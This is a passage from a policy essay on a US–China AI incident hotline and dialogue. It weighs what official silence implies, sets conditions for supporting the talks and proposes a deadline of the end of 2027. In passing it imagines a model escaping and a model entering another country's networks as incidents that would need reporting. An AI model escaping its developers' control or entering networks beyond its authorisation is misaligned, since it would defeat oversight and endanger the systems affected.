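The same reply applies to AI at present. Neither Trump nor Xi has publicly offered to slow development, so the incident channel cannot have displaced an agreement to do so. The talks could also be a place to raise the subject. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, wanted the two governments to use the September session to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, although neither government's account mentions this.

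Modest talks would be more likely to displace stronger limits after a serious accident, when the public might demand strict rules and officials could cite the talks as proof that they already had the problem under control.

### Why silence proves little

If one government warned the other about an escaped model, both might keep the message secret. The company that developed the model would want to protect its reputation, and the governments would not want to reveal how they monitor their networks. Outsiders are even less likely to hear about a crisis that a private call prevented. The public learnt of General Milley's calls to his Chinese counterpart only months after he made them.

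Suppose there is an even chance that the incident channel is already working, and that a working channel would have had a 5 per cent chance of producing a publicly known warning in the ten weeks since the governments announced it. Ten weeks without a warning should then lower the estimate that the channel is working only from 50 to about 49 per cent.

The lack of any announcement that the line exists is more informative, because governments have less reason to hide its existence. The Americans and Soviets published the route of their hotline cable in 1963. If we start with a 50 per cent chance that a working AI line exists, and assume a 60 per cent chance that the two governments would have announced one, their silence should lower the estimate to about 29 per cent. These numbers are guesses, but they show why a critic can reasonably complain that mechanisms such as this line are missing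 and still has little basis for saying that the talks have prevented nothing.

Advocates can't count supposed secret successes in favor of the talks, because secrecy could equally hide failures, such as a warning that someone ignored or an accident that a government decided not to report.

### When to support the talks and when to leave

A sceptic should support the talks as long as Washington gives up nothing for them. Export controls should stay off the agenda, and American officials should share methods for testing models but not test questions or details of how a model works. The sceptic should also insist that both governments admit which mechanisms are still missing. Judging by what is public, the present talks largely meet the first two conditions but not the third. Someone who shares McGuire's doubts can therefore support the talks for now and still favour tighter chip controls.

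This position could become harder to hold if tighter controls drove Beijing away, but so far they have not.

Advocates need a deadline, because otherwise every failure can become a reason for another meeting. The end of 2027 would be reasonable. By then the two governments should have named the offices that answer the line, tested it, agreed on some incidents they must report, and brought people who test models into at least two working sessions. If they have done none of this, officials are mostly producing announcements, and advocates should work on domestic rules and expert contacts instead. One private dialogue on AI and national security had lasted seven years by mid-2026, according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026).

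Advocates should withdraw their support sooner if a government demands chips in return for accident warnings. They should do the same if there is proof that a government used a warning to attack the network it described, or deliberately hid an accident that the two sides had agreed to report. Advocates who care most about stronger limits should also withdraw their support if either government begins to cite the dialogue as a reason not to regulate its own companies.

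A single cancelled meeting should not be enough reason to end the talks. China suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, but the two countries resumed them that November. If the AI meetings did end, the governments should still keep the incident line open. Doing so would take little effort, and if one country's model entered the other's networks, its government would need a way to alert the other.
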